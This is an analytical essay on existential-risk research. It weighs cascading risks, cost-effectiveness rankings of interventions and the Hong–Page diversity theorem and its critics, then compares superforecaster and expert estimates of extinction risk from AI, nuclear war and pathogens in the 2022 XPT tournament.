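Haydn Belfield answered Ord with a result from Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who had studied how island nations would cope with various disasters. New Zealand grows plenty of food but moves it by road, and it had closed its only oil refinery, so having a refinery might make the country more resilient. Belfield doubted that anyone would have found this using a simple model, and thought it was concrete enough to suggest to the government.

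This finding is the kind of clear, checkable insight Ord asked for. A refinery would help only while the country had crude oil, however. The finding gives the country something to fix, but it does not change the ranking of the hazards, because a fuel shortage could follow a war, a pandemic or a volcanic eruption.

John Halstead challenged the complex approach more directly in the same comments. He said he had already considered indirect routes in his long report on climate change, such as climate change leading to civil conflict, political instability and then war between states. He saw no reason why cascades should change the ranking of the top causes, because AI and widely available bioweapons could cause cascades too.

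In another forum discussion, Halstead said he had never seen anyone argue that working on climate change was the best way to reduce the risk from AI or biological weapons. An opponent suggested that a terrible heatwave could cause crop failure and migration, which could lead to nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Halstead replied that bad water pricing also strains relations between the two countries, but that this does not make fixing water pricing the best way to prevent a war.

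I find no easy answer to this on behalf of someone who wants to reduce only one risk.

Such a person should usually work on that risk directly. The reply is weaker against a measure that helps with several risks but is nobody's first choice for any one of them. Cutting four separate risks by 0.3 points each removes about 1.2 points of risk in total, more than a specialised measure that cuts one risk by a full point.

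Halstead also objected that Futerman's reasoning applied to too many problems. If climate change could add as much as a percentage point of existential risk through cascades, then so could antimicrobial resistance, housing regulation, the drug war and many other problems that do similar economic damage. Together, they would make existential catastrophe almost certain.

This argument adds the contributions together, which doesn't work when the risks interact. If ten conditions are all necessary for the same 1% catastrophe, removing any one of them would reduce risk by one percentage point. Adding their contributions therefore gives 10%, although the total risk is only 1%. Halstead's conclusion would follow only if many of these problems could cause catastrophes more or less independently.

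His historical argument, which does not depend on adding anything, is that if bad weather could easily bring down the global system, it should have done so already. The world of 1980 was poorer and less able to adapt, and deaths from weather disasters have fallen dramatically over the past century. Futerman answered that the highly globalised economy is recent, and that if a cascade had a 5% chance of happening in a century, nobody should expect to have seen one yet. The record is therefore evidence against a very fragile world, but provides little evidence about a moderately fragile one.

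When Halstead asked for a number, Futerman guessed that climate change adds between less than 0.01 and 2 percentage points to existential risk, but expressed little confidence in such estimates. That range runs from negligible to not far below Ord's figure for engineered pandemics. Futerman also thinks that claiming something will not contribute to existential risk requires more evidence than claiming it plausibly could. Applying this rule to everything would produce a long, unranked list of possible contributors, which is what critics of pluralism fear.

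### Ranking measures instead of hazards

One compromise is to rank the things people could do. In their integrated assessment, Baum and Barrett would score each measure like this:

cost-effectiveness = (chance of global catastrophe without the measure − chance with it) ÷ cost

The full formula also multiplies by the severity of a global catastrophe. They treat severity as the same for every catastrophe, so it cancels out when they compare two measures. They acknowledge that this is a simplification.

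Suppose that, in the version of the example with independent failures, $300 million would halve the risk from A and $50 million would halve the chance of food failure. The first project would reduce the total risk by 1.5 points and the second by 0.5. The food project would therefore reduce risk twice as much per dollar, even though A is the larger risk.

A donor with exactly $300 million might still choose the project on A. The donor would do better with the food project only if other measures, funded with the remaining $250 million, saved more than one further point. Baum and Barrett compare this to packing a knapsack, where one large item may be worth more or less than several small ones that fit in the same space.

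Protecting food supplies looks even better when we consider other hazards. Nuclear war, asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions can all block sunlight and ruin harvests, so food stockpiles and ways of growing food locally would help after any of them. Spare capacity in supply chains is useful in an even wider range of disasters. Baum and Barrett note that when one measure reduces two risks, it matters less which is larger.

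The sizes of the risks still matter when comparing resilience with other measures. Resilience doesn't help against a disaster that kills everybody at the start, and Baum and Barrett include a hostile superintelligence among the few hazards that might do this. If AI accounts for most existential risk, as Ord's estimates imply, a resilience programme leaves most of the problem untouched. It would rank much higher on reducing global catastrophic risk, where survival and recovery count for more.

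Some measures reduce one risk and increase another, and these need the most careful estimates. A safe superintelligence might prevent many other catastrophes, so the case for launching a superintelligence depends both on the chance that it turns out to be hostile and on how dangerous the world would be without it. Because of such connections, Baum and Barrett recommend assessing whole systems of risk and sets of measures together.

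### What researchers can put numbers on

People have tried to estimate the size of risk factors. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the pseudonymous poppinfresh (2022) put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100 at about 35%, and of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%. The author then combined several routes from war to catastrophe and estimated an existential risk of 1% to 2%.

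That would make a risk factor at least ten times as large as Ord's figure for nuclear war, which is supposed to be a direct risk. The two figures overlap because the war estimate includes nuclear weapons as one of its routes, so adding them would count some of the risk twice. poppinfresh expected some of the probabilities to change by a factor of ten with more research. The model leaves out the effects of international tension short of war, because it was unclear whether they raise or lower the risk. Tension makes cooperation harder, but it might also lead countries to adopt different policies, so they don't all make the same mistake.

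Even a well-understood hazard is hard to measure when its effects depend on society. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids of a given size hit the Earth, and physicists can calculate the energy released. But Baum and Barrett say it is unclear what a 200-megaton impact would do to people, either immediately or over the long term. They consider the aftermath of catastrophes the largest area of uncertainty in the field.

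More recent work on systemic risk has organised the problem without solving it. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) suggest that humanity faces global catastrophic "risk – not risks", to which many things contribute. Besides hazards and vulnerabilities, their framework includes amplification, in which a shock grows much larger, and latent risk, such as termination shock, which stays dormant until conditions change.

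The review argues that the world has probably become more vulnerable to very large shocks, because it is more interconnected, less diverse and more dependent on technology. Some of these trends are easy to measure. For example, the number of air passengers rose from 2 billion to 4 billion a year between 2000 and 2019, which helps diseases spread. The effect on overall risk is harder to work out, because connections also help countries make up for local shortages. The review borrows the image of a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. Tying them together makes each one less likely to fall, but it also means that any fall would bring them all down.

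Arnscheidt and colleagues do not estimate how likely such a collapse is, and they say their framework is not a complete causal model. They describe the situation as deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities. In terms of the worked example, they give good reasons to think that a pandemic would raise the chance of food failure above 10%, but no way to tell whether it would pass 30%. They hope to find leverage points, where a small intervention would greatly reduce the risk, but note that nobody has yet compiled the candidates across the main sources of risk.

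*The need for a new narrative*, a paper for the UN's disaster risk office, argues that formal risk assessment may be the wrong tool for global systemic threats. It proposes a version of the precautionary principle, along with limits that societies should not cross. Halstead objects that researchers have made up some of the proposed environmental limits, and that a limit seems to imply that nothing matters once the world has passed it.

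Futerman is more sympathetic to limits but argues that precaution gives no guidance when every option is dangerous, as may be true of solar geoengineering. Using it risks termination shock and international conflict, while refusing it leaves the world exposed to more warming. A government deciding whether to use it must still judge which danger is greater, even if its only evidence is a set of scenarios without probabilities.

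## Does a wider range of methods and researchers improve judgement?

When evidence is as thin as it is for solar geoengineering, people have to rely on judgement. Cremer and Kemp think a more varied field would judge better. They rely on a 2004 result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, known as "diversity trumps ability". As they present it, a diverse group of problem-solvers is more accurate than a less diverse one, even if each of its members is less accurate. They infer that researchers would better predict how extinction might happen, and how to prevent it, if the field invited cognitive diversity, built flat institutions and avoided conflicts of interest.

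Hong and Page did find a result, but their problem-solvers are small search programs whose task is very different from predicting extinction.

### The Hong–Page result

The main evidence is a computer simulation that *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) repeated and extended. The task is to find a high point on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height between 1 and 100. A solver is an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, so there are 1,320 possible solvers. The solver with the list 3, 7, 12 checks the point three steps ahead and moves there if it is higher. It then tries seven steps, then twelve, and repeats the list until none of the three jumps leads to a higher point. In a group, each solver starts where the previous one got stuck, and the group stops when no member can improve on the current point.

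Grim and colleagues compared the nine solvers with the best individual scores against nine picked at random. Over 1,000 different rings, the random groups reached an average height of 94.82 and the groups of top scorers reached 92.53. The random group did better 97.6% of the time. The top scorers did worse because they were too alike. On one ring, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists, so when one got stuck, the others had few new jumps to try.

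Hong and Page also published a theorem to explain the simulation. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example that meets the theorem's conditions. The example has four possible answers, and each solver either keeps a starting answer or replaces it with another.

| Starting answer | Value | Solver 1 gives | Solver 2 gives | Solver 3 gives |
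|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | b | a | b |
| b | 0.50 | b | c | b |
| c | 0.75 | d | c | c |
| d | 1.00 | d | d | d |

Averaged over the four starting points, Solver 1 scores 0.75 and the other two score about 0.69 each. Two copies of Solver 1 still score 0.75, because from a they both get stuck at b. Solvers 2 and 3 can get from a to b to c, and together they score about 0.81, so two weaker solvers beat two copies of the best one. But adding Solver 3 to Solver 1 does not raise the score, even though they differ, because Solver 3 cannot move on from b either. Differences between solvers help only when one can move on from a point where the others are stuck.

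### Thompson's criticism and the replies

The theorem assumes that for every answer short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve on it. It also assumes that all solvers value the answers in the same way, that none ever makes an answer worse, and that none can always find the best answer alone. It follows almost at once that the whole pool will find the best answer and that copies of the top solver sometimes won't. The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that the theorem contains little more than this. The theorem was also wrong as originally stated, because it needs a further condition that no two answers are equally good.

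Thompson used a die to show how strange the comparison is. Each face stands for one of six solvers. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce at least one copy of every solver, while the best fifty from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly all be copies of the same one. The varied fifty win, but no employer chooses between two such groups. Ten similar people painting a house would divide up the walls, whereas ten copies of one program would all paint the same wall.

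Thompson also thought the simulation showed the value of randomness and had nothing to do with diversity. Computer scientists have long used randomness to improve algorithms. Groups that were as diverse as possible on Hong and Page's measure did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

This last criticism has not held up well. Hong and Page's measure compares lists position by position, so it rates 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though they contain the same jumps. Grim and colleagues designed groups to cover as many different jumps as possible, and these did significantly better than random groups. They also report that Page repaired the theorem by adding a condition about ties, and that Kuehn's 2017 reply showed that Thompson's other objections do little to undermine political theorists' use of the result.

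Grim and colleagues still reject the popular reading that diverse groups beat experts. Experts have skill that carries over from one problem to the next, whereas the top scorers on a random ring are merely lucky, since doing well on one ring doesn't predict doing well on another. To model expertise, they made the rings smoother by setting random heights only at intervals and joining them with straight slopes. Similar lists then did well on ring after ring, and once the intervals averaged more than about four points, the top scorers beat the random groups, though only narrowly. The random groups won again when solvers could choose from a much wider range of jumps.

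It matters whether skill at judging one existential risk carries over to another. Someone who judges pandemic risk well may or may not judge AI risk well, and nobody can measure this directly because there have been no existential catastrophes to score predictions against.

### From the ring to real risks

A solver on the ring can see the height of its current point, and when one solver finds a higher point, all the others recognise it as better. A researcher who lowers an estimate of AI risk from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 cannot see whether the new estimate is better, and colleagues may think it is worse. *The more the merrier?* (2018), a study of group decisions on strategic problems, found that large groups may have no advantage when a problem is complex and a right answer is hard to demonstrate, and existential risk is an extreme case of such a problem.

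The assumption that everyone values answers in the same way is particularly awkward for pluralists, who want to include people with different moral views. If members disagree about which answers are better, the group can keep returning to the same ones. Romaniega constructed a rival theorem in which members can disagree and disagreement halts the search. In it, a group of able and similar solvers beats a very diverse group in which just one member makes one answer worse. This theorem is no better a guide to real research than the original, because Romaniega also chose the assumptions that produce the result, but it shows how easily a change in assumptions can change which group wins.

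*Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that Hong and Page's models give no reliable evidence of when it does. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson draws a modest lesson that none of the criticism undermines, which is that it isn't true by definition that the best team consists of the best individuals. This is a good answer to a donor who would simply hire the ten most impressive people, but Cremer and Kemp need much more. The model doesn't include hierarchies, conflicts of interest, nationality or gender, and its solvers differ only in the jumps they make when searching for a solution.

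The result applies better to the search for ways to reduce risk. Once somebody had raised the worry about New Zealand's oil refinery, other people could check it. People who know about shipping, farming or disease control would probably notice different weak points, and each could build on what the others found.

The alternative, choosing people by ability, is also difficult. In the comments on the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, Futerman doubted that it makes sense to call anyone an expert on existential catastrophes, which have never happened. But Halstead thought that who writes something explains much of the variation in its quality, and he would trust a report with paid expert reviewers over the median peer-reviewed study. They may both be partly right, because readers can tell who handles evidence carefully and gets the arithmetic right without knowing whose estimate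 of extinction risk is closest.

### When another estimate helps

Estimating a risk is more like guessing the weight of an ox than searching for a high point. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* (2012) cites earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when people estimated a quantity, while ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems. A simple piece of algebra, often called the diversity prediction theorem, explains why diversity can help with estimates:

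(group estimate − true value)² = average of (individual estimate − true value)² − average of (individual estimate − group estimate)²

The group estimate is the plain average of the individual ones. The last term is the variance, which measures how spread out the estimates are. Each person's error is their difference from the group average plus the group average's difference from the truth. Squaring these errors and averaging them gives the identity, since the cross term disappears because differences from an average add up to zero.

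Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 12, 14 and 16. All three guesses are too high, so averaging them to get 14 does little good. A fourth person's guess of 2 would bring the average down to 11, but a guess of 40 would raise it to 20.5.

| Estimates | Group estimate | Average squared error of individuals | Variance | Squared error of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 14, 16 | 14 | 18.67 | 2.67 | 16 |
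| 12, 14, 16, 2 | 11 | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| 12, 14, 16, 40 | 20.5 | 239 | 128.75 | 110.25 |

The person who guesses 2 is further from the truth than any of the first three, but cuts the group's error from 16 to 1 because the mistake is in the opposite direction. The person who guesses 40 adds far more diversity but makes the group's error much larger. In this example, any guess between −18 and 14 reduces the group's error, and any guess outside that range increases it. Whether a newcomer helps depends on whether their error offsets the error the group already has.

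Because variance is never negative, the group's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of its members, but it can easily exceed the best member's. The person who guessed 12 has a squared error of only 4, so anyone who knew that this person was the most accurate should have ignored the other two.

Page said in a lecture that crowds go badly wrong when like-minded people are all mistaken. Romaniega criticises this for implying that a large error requires low diversity. The row with the guess of 40 is a counterexample. Romaniega acknowledges that Page has explained the point correctly elsewhere.

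Nobody knows the true level of existential risk, so nobody knows which newcomers would improve the field's estimates. Suppose the field's average estimate for AI is 10%. If the true risk is 1%, inviting sceptics will probably improve the average, but if it is 30%, inviting them will make it worse. The fact that the field's members think alike is a reason to be less sure of the 10%, but not to lower it, because it doesn't show whether the estimate is too high or too low.

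The way people combine estimates also affects how much a sceptic's view counts. If one person puts a risk at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%. If the sceptic's estimate then falls a hundredfold, to 0.001%, the average is still about 5%. The geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale, would fall from 1% to 0.1%. A field could therefore invite a wide range of people and still lose most of the benefit by using the ordinary average.

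### Agreement between independent methods

Agreement among several methods is stronger evidence for a ranking if the methods make their mistakes independently. Suppose nuclear war is a larger risk than AI, and each of three methods has a 20% chance of wrongly putting AI ahead. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three make this mistake is 0.8%. If all three rely on the same faulty survey, that chance could be as high as 20%.

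The biologist Richard Levins made a similar argument in 1966 about ecological models, all of which simplify nature and are therefore false in some way. He thought that when models with different simplifications give the same result, the result probably doesn't come from any one of the simplifications. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models can also agree because they share an assumption that may be false.

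This objection matters a great deal because the field is so small. Cremer and Kemp note that Ord's estimate for AI relied on a survey of machine learning researchers. An analyst who treated the estimate and the survey as independent sources would count some of the same opinions twice. Similarly, if the same twenty people supply the judgements for a fault tree, a set of scenarios and a forecasting exercise, agreement among the three provides little more evidence than one result.

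The methods also have to answer the same question. A scenario without probabilities can reveal a route to catastrophe that a forecaster missed, but it can't confirm or contradict an estimate of 1 in 10. Some of the methods pluralists favour would therefore improve the list of things to consider without making the ranking more robust.

### Exploring and exploiting

Pluralists can argue that a varied field would learn more over time, even if they can't show that it would be more accurate today. In a 2019 paper on existential risk and creativity, the philosopher Adrian Currie pictured research as a landscape whose peaks are important findings. Researchers can exploit a known peak or explore for others. Currie thought existential risk research should lean towards exploring, because it studies unprecedented events that nobody can test by experiment, and its researchers are still unsure which questions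 to ask and which disciplines matter.

Whether an untried method is worth exploring depends partly on how much time is left. Suppose a researcher makes one unit of progress a year with a known method. An untried method has a 10% chance of being three times as productive, and it takes a year's work to find out. Trying it means giving up one unit of progress for an expected gain of 0.2 units in each later year, so a researcher working alone would need five more years to break even. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years should stick with the known method.

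In a field of twenty researchers, one can try the new method while the other nineteen carry on, and if it works, all twenty can switch. The field still loses one unit, but the expected gain rises to four units a year, which makes up the loss in three months. So even people who are worried about the next few years have good reason to want a few colleagues exploring. This calculation doesn't establish how many, and the second or tenth explorer will probably find less than the first.

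A research community can do better if its members spread out over several approaches, even though each of them might prefer the one that looks most promising. Philosophers of science call this the division of research labour. Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues (2023), in *Social and cognitive diversity in science*, list it among the reasons philosophers give for valuing diversity, along with a wider supply of cognitive resources and better checks on bias. Reijula (2016), in *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, found in a simulation that a mixture of learning strategies helped only when problems were difficult enough, as those in existential risk presumably are.

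My example assumed that the other nineteen would hear about a better method and recognise it. Close contact helps good ideas spread, but it can also make everybody think alike before they have explored much. *Group problem solving* (2024) examines this trade-off with simulations. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that mixing people of different abilities helped, and that keeping people with similar knowledge together helped in the long run because it preserved more variety across the network.

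That finding is in tension with the 2023 statement, whose signatories didn't want to "merely respect each other at a distance" and hoped for active engagement across the field. A few separate schools that read one another's work might preserve more variety than one large, friendly community. However, the finding comes from simulations, and *Network structure shapes the impact of diversity in collective learning* (2024) notes that empirical studies have found both positive and negative effects of diversity on group performance.

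### Keeping out the weeds

An obvious objection is that "diversity" doesn't specify which kinds are wanted. In the comments on the 2023 statement, a reader called Quinn asked for whitelists and blacklists showing which neglected ideas deserve another look and which deserve their neglect. Halstead pointed out that homophobes and people who want China to invade Taiwan are also underrepresented in the field, and that the signatories presumably didn't want more of them. He argued that since everybody already thinks some kinds of diversity are good and others bad, a call for more diversity has no content without criteria for telling them apart.

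Futerman replied that calling diversity a strength doesn't mean it always is one, and agreed that the field has to exclude someone. Futerman would keep out racists, for example, because they would drive away many people who could do good work. Futerman also raised a harder case, asking why the field shouldn't include people who think God will bring about the apocalypse. But Futerman thought a more pluralistic community would be better at working out its limits than 18 signatories trying to set them in advance.

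This is a weak reply to Halstead, because the people a field lets in first will help decide whom it lets in later. Another commenter, who seemed to know CSER from the inside, made the related point that some unorthodox groups there were much more activist than others and crowded out the quieter ones. Futerman hoped that spreading control of funding would help, but didn't expect it to solve the problem.

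Futerman gave Quinn a better answer, with some actual research programmes. They included:

- studying vulnerability and exposure, as disaster researchers do
- mapping how different catastrophes could cascade, to find the best places to intervene
- identifying the organisations that create the most risk and studying how to limit their power to do so
- developing a conservative political philosophy of existential risk, based on Edmund Burke

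A funder could use this list to decide what to support, but couldn't do so with the statement itself. Futerman also suggested a lottery among all proposals that cross a certain bar. This removes the need to rank those proposals, though somebody still has to set the bar.

Halstead also feared that calls for diversity would make effective altruism, which he reckoned makes up less than 1% of the movements trying to do good, resemble the other 99%. The world would then lose a distinctive approach, even though effective altruism itself would contain more views. Gomez and Lazer's result lends this argument some support. Futerman replied that the statement was about existential risk studies, a broader field to which effective altruists would still contribute.

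People who rank AI first complain instead that critics rarely argue against the ranking directly. One forum commenter was tired of hearing that the field was biased, homogeneous or too fond of the wrong authors. The commenter wanted an argument that, for example, the chance of AI killing everyone this century is below 2%, or that nothing can be done about it. Another replied that this demand forces critics to work within the quantitative framework they are criticising. A third still considered AI and biological risks extremely significant, but thought other methods might lead to different ways of reducing them.

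The complaint is fair when critics use the field's make-up as evidence that its estimate of the risk from AI is too high, because a group of similar people can be wrong in either direction, as the example with the four guesses showed. It is less fair to someone who only wants to change how researchers study AI or what they do about it. The commenter accepted that naming a specific problem or vulnerability more pressing than AI would count as a direct argument, and a critic can do that without giving a rival probability.

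Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest that a simple threshold or plausibility test could stop the field from spending its resources on highly improbable or fictional events. Elsewhere they call a pathway plausible if it is consistent with our background knowledge. That standard would admit both hostile AI and most climate cascades, but a stricter one might well have excluded AI twenty years ago.

Hasok Chang asks how a pluralist can keep out bad ideas. The question is easier to answer if accepting an idea and pursuing it are separate decisions. *Rationally warranted promise* defines accepting an idea as treating it as true, or at least as well supported, and pursuing it as spending effort to develop and test it. Pursuit can reasonably start from an analogy or a hunch, because the evidence often doesn't exist yet, but it still has to justify the resources it uses. If two projects need the same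 resources, researchers should prefer the one with the larger expected gain in knowledge, and if the expected gains are equal, the one that needs fewer resources.

The best projects are informative whatever the result. The paper's example is the search for the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, where ruling out the particle would have been as informative as finding it. In the earlier example of a pandemic combined with a food failure, the ranking changed if food systems failed in more than 30% of pandemics, so a study that could show whether the true figure was above or below 30% would be useful either way.

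On this view, a field can fund work on climate cascades without including them in its ranking, just as it once funded work on AI when the case for worrying about it was mostly speculation. The test for entering the ranking would be stricter than the test for getting a grant. But a funder with a limited budget still has to prioritise among research projects. *Rationally warranted promise* leaves that choice to knowledgeable evaluators, whose judgement usually can't be reduced to a calculation. In existential risk studies, people also disagree about who those evaluators should be.

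## Do different groups and methods agree on which risks are largest?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, asked two kinds of evaluator the same questions about human extinction. Their answers help test the claim that pluralism destroys the field's ranking. If it does, different groups should rank the risks differently. Both groups thought AI was the most likely of the named hazards to cause extinction this century, but they disagreed about which came second. When asked about the death of a tenth of humanity instead, they also disagreed about which hazard was most likely to cause it.

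### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions about the next year or two. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and people who work on existential risk in general.

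The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams that debated the forecasts and wrote down the best reasons for high and low estimates. The institute offered prizes for good arguments because it wanted to know whether either group could persuade the other.

The tournament could not check forecasts about 2100 against outcomes, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports some evidence that people who do this well are also accurate about the near future. It is unknown whether they are accurate about the end of the century.

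For the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained, and a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years. The table gives median estimates for 2100. The AI figures come from Hadshar's post, the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the figures for disease from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

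| Hazard | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, domain experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, domain experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Domain experts are specialists in the hazard concerned, so the ranking in the expert columns combines the views of about 30 people on AI, 13 on nuclear weapons and seven on disease, rather than those of a single group.

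### Similar ratios, different probabilities

AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times as high as superforecasters did, and nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear weapons about seven times as high. Because these ratios are similar, AI comes out roughly five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction whether one uses the experts' estimates or the superforecasters'.

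Individuals showed a similar pattern. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that people who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Someone who is pessimistic about every risk raises all their estimates by roughly the same factor, which doesn't change their ranking.

A fivefold lead is far less secure than the hundredfold lead in Ord's estimates, though. Hadshar says that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks, but their ratios of AI risk to nuclear risk differ by a factor of about twenty. Ord was estimating something slightly different, since his figures include collapses from which humanity never recovers and run to 2120, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of this size. A tenfold error in either of the superforecasters' estimates could reverse the order of the two risks. A donor who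 used those estimates could also reasonably prefer nuclear work if it were somewhat more neglected or easier to make progress on.

### Nuclear war or engineered pathogens?

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Domain experts considered engineered pathogens nearly twice as great a risk as nuclear weapons, and Ord considered them about thirty times as great. The ratio between the two risks therefore differs about 250-fold between the superforecasters and Ord. Engineered pandemics usually rank near the top of the list, but that position depends heavily on whose estimates are used.

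Much of this disagreement is about what happens after a disaster begins. Dividing the extinction estimate by the catastrophe estimate gives the chance that a catastrophe would go on to kill nearly everybody, but only roughly, because the two medians may come from different people.

| Hazard | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 18% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 2% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1% | 33% |

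Experts and superforecasters differed less than fourfold on the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens, but a hundredfold on the chance of extinction from them. The experts' estimates imply that about one in three such catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about one in eighty for the superforecasters' estimates.

The nuclear estimates show a milder version of the same pattern. Experts thought a nuclear catastrophe was twice as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction over seven times as likely. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the groups may disagree more about nuclear winter than about the chance of war. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would. Several pointed out that the fighting would probably spare remote Pacific islands and much of the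 Southern Hemisphere.

The pathogen figures are the least reliable. The institute kept questions about biological catastrophe and extinction out of the main tournament because it feared that discussing them would spread dangerous ideas. Participants instead answered them in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. Only seven biorisk experts completed the second survey, down from 14, so their median is the fourth-highest answer, and it could have moved a long way if one or two people had changed their minds.

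Superforecasters also cut their estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens about tenfold between the surveys. Their earlier estimate would have been about equal to, or slightly above, their final estimate for nuclear weapons. Williams writes that every group ranked biological risk last among the three human-made risks, which is true of the catastrophe estimates but not of the domain experts' median estimates for extinction.

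### From extinction to mass death

Superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but five times as likely to kill almost everyone. Two superforecasters who agreed on these estimates could therefore still rank the risks differently, with nuclear war first if they ranked by the chance of mass deaths and AI first if they ranked by the chance of extinction. AI ranks first on both measures in the experts' estimates.

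Disease looks much more important when the death threshold is lower. In the main tournament, the median probability given to an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years was 4% among superforecasters and 10.25% among biorisk experts. In the later survey, the same people gave 0.8% and 3% for the death of 10% of humanity.

The published rankings have no entry for climate change, which the tournament covered with questions about temperatures and clean technology, so they can't settle the dispute between Halstead and Futerman about cascades. They may omit other risks too. Superforecasters put the total risk of extinction at 1%, but their medians for the named hazards add up to a little under 0.5%. Separate medians don't have to add up to the median for the total, so the gap isn't an estimate of any particular risk, but it could reflect threats the organisers didn't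 ask about or combinations of hazards.

The groups agreed more about where to spend. The institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and put AI second. Hadshar suggests they thought AI deserved less funding than nuclear risk in total but was underfunded at the margin. If so, people who rank the risks differently can still agree on where additional money should go.

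### How the forecasts have turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong?* that AI had advanced much faster than either group expected. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

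This affects the ranking, because the superforecasters' low figure for AI rested partly on their expectation that progress would be slow. After the tournament, 78 of them re-estimated the chance of extinction, assuming that artificial general intelligence (defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour) arrives by 2070. Their median for 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

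Faster progress should therefore increase AI's lead over nuclear weapons as a cause of extinction. It might also put AI first in the superforecasters' ranking of catastrophes. Their AI estimate would have to nearly double for that to happen, but they weren't asked how assuming faster progress would change it.

Experts were less wrong than superforecasters about AI, but this does not show that they were right about extinction. The two groups were about equally accurate across the resolved questions, and experts did worse on some of them. For example, experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between an individual's accuracy on these questions and their view of any long-term risk.

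Individual forecasters of both kinds were less accurate than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the rule still did better. This is decent evidence for consulting many people about the next few years, but weaker evidence for doing so about extinction, where the trend so far is zero and the forecasters may share a bias that a median cannot remove.

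Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side moved the other much in four months of discussion. Some of the reasons may be practical. Participants who commented on the institute's announcement remembered slow replies, hasty notes and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Small face-to-face groups might have done better.

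The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts gave it 9%. Most of the forecasts about catastrophe and extinction will remain untested for much longer. Even for those that resolve in 2030, the probabilities are so low that a few years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence of their accuracy.

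### What different methods measure

Comparing methods is harder than comparing groups, because researchers rarely apply the same method to every risk. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 66 sources on 13 kinds of hazard. Researchers estimated asteroid risk with astronomical models and supervolcano risk from the geological record, while every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion.

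A list that ranks AI first and asteroids last therefore compares opinions about AI risk with something closer to measurements of asteroid risk. The order may still be right, but no other method had independently estimated the risk from AI.

Using one method would not guarantee agreement either. Researchers estimated the chance that experiments on modified influenza would cause a pandemic by combining the chance of a laboratory infection with the chance that biosecurity fails. Beard and colleagues found that two estimates from this simple model differed by a factor of more than ten million. By comparison, the largest gap between groups in the tournament table is a factor of a hundred.

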